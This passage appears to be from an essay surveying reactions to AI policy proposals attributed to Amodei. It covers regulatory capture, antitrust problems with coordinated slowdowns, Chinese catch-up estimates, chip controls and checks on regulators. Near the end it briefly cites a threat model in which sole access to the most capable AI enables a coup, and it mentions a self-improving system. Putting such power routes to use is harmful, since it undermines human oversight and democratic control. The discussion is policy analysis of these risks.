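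This complaint differs from Stigler's usual one. The framework behind the draft exempts smaller developers, so it would be an odd way to keep them out. Any protection the draft gives Anthropic is mainly from the government. People who fear capture therefore have at least as much reason to watch for weak rules as for strict ones. In his November essay, Amodei asks for more than the draft did. He says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, a position Mowshowitz strongly supports.

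### Is it legal to slow down together?

Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, even if they have a good reason. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. That agreement slowed a safety technology instead of a dangerous one, but the lawsuit shows that antitrust law can apply to deals about the pace of research.

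Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, which could mean a waiver. A waiver for safety limits would have to be narrow, because it could also protect agreements to keep prices high or divide up customers. Companies could avoid part of this problem by each adopting the same published limit independently, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. A law imposing the limit on everyone would avoid more of it.

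### Would laggards catch up?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers are less likely than it might seem to overtake American ones if the Americans slow down, because Chinese developers benefit from following and would then have less to follow. ChinaTalk estimates that they lag by six to seven months, and would lag by 13 to 14 months if they could not follow.

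Giving up computing power also slows progress less than one might expect. If each step in capability needs ten times as much computing as the last, a developer that gives up half its computing falls only about 0.3 of a step behind. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting computing or automated research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. That supports a modest slowdown, but it is much weaker support for a long halt by one country, since followers would keep improving on their own, if more slowly.

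Amodei wants tighter chip controls, which could protect the lead for longer. A column in The New Indian Express applies a model by Roussel and colleagues to his plan. In that model, a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but a shortage of chips doesn't increase that fear. The column complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing. It adds that measures meant to slow China would also slow countries like India.

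### Who would restrain the regulator?

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An official who can only forbid a model is less dangerous than someone who owns one, but a government that keeps a model from everyone else may be able to use it itself. Davidson and colleagues describe sole access to the most capable systems as one route to a coup.

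The summer suspensions show that a government can already hold models back with few published rules. A law could make this power safer by stating when officials may use it, requiring them to give reasons and letting companies appeal. The judge in Anthropic's draft would be one such safeguard. But a court that could stop an official from abusing the power could also delay an official who was right, and there might not be much time for a hearing if a system were improving itself.
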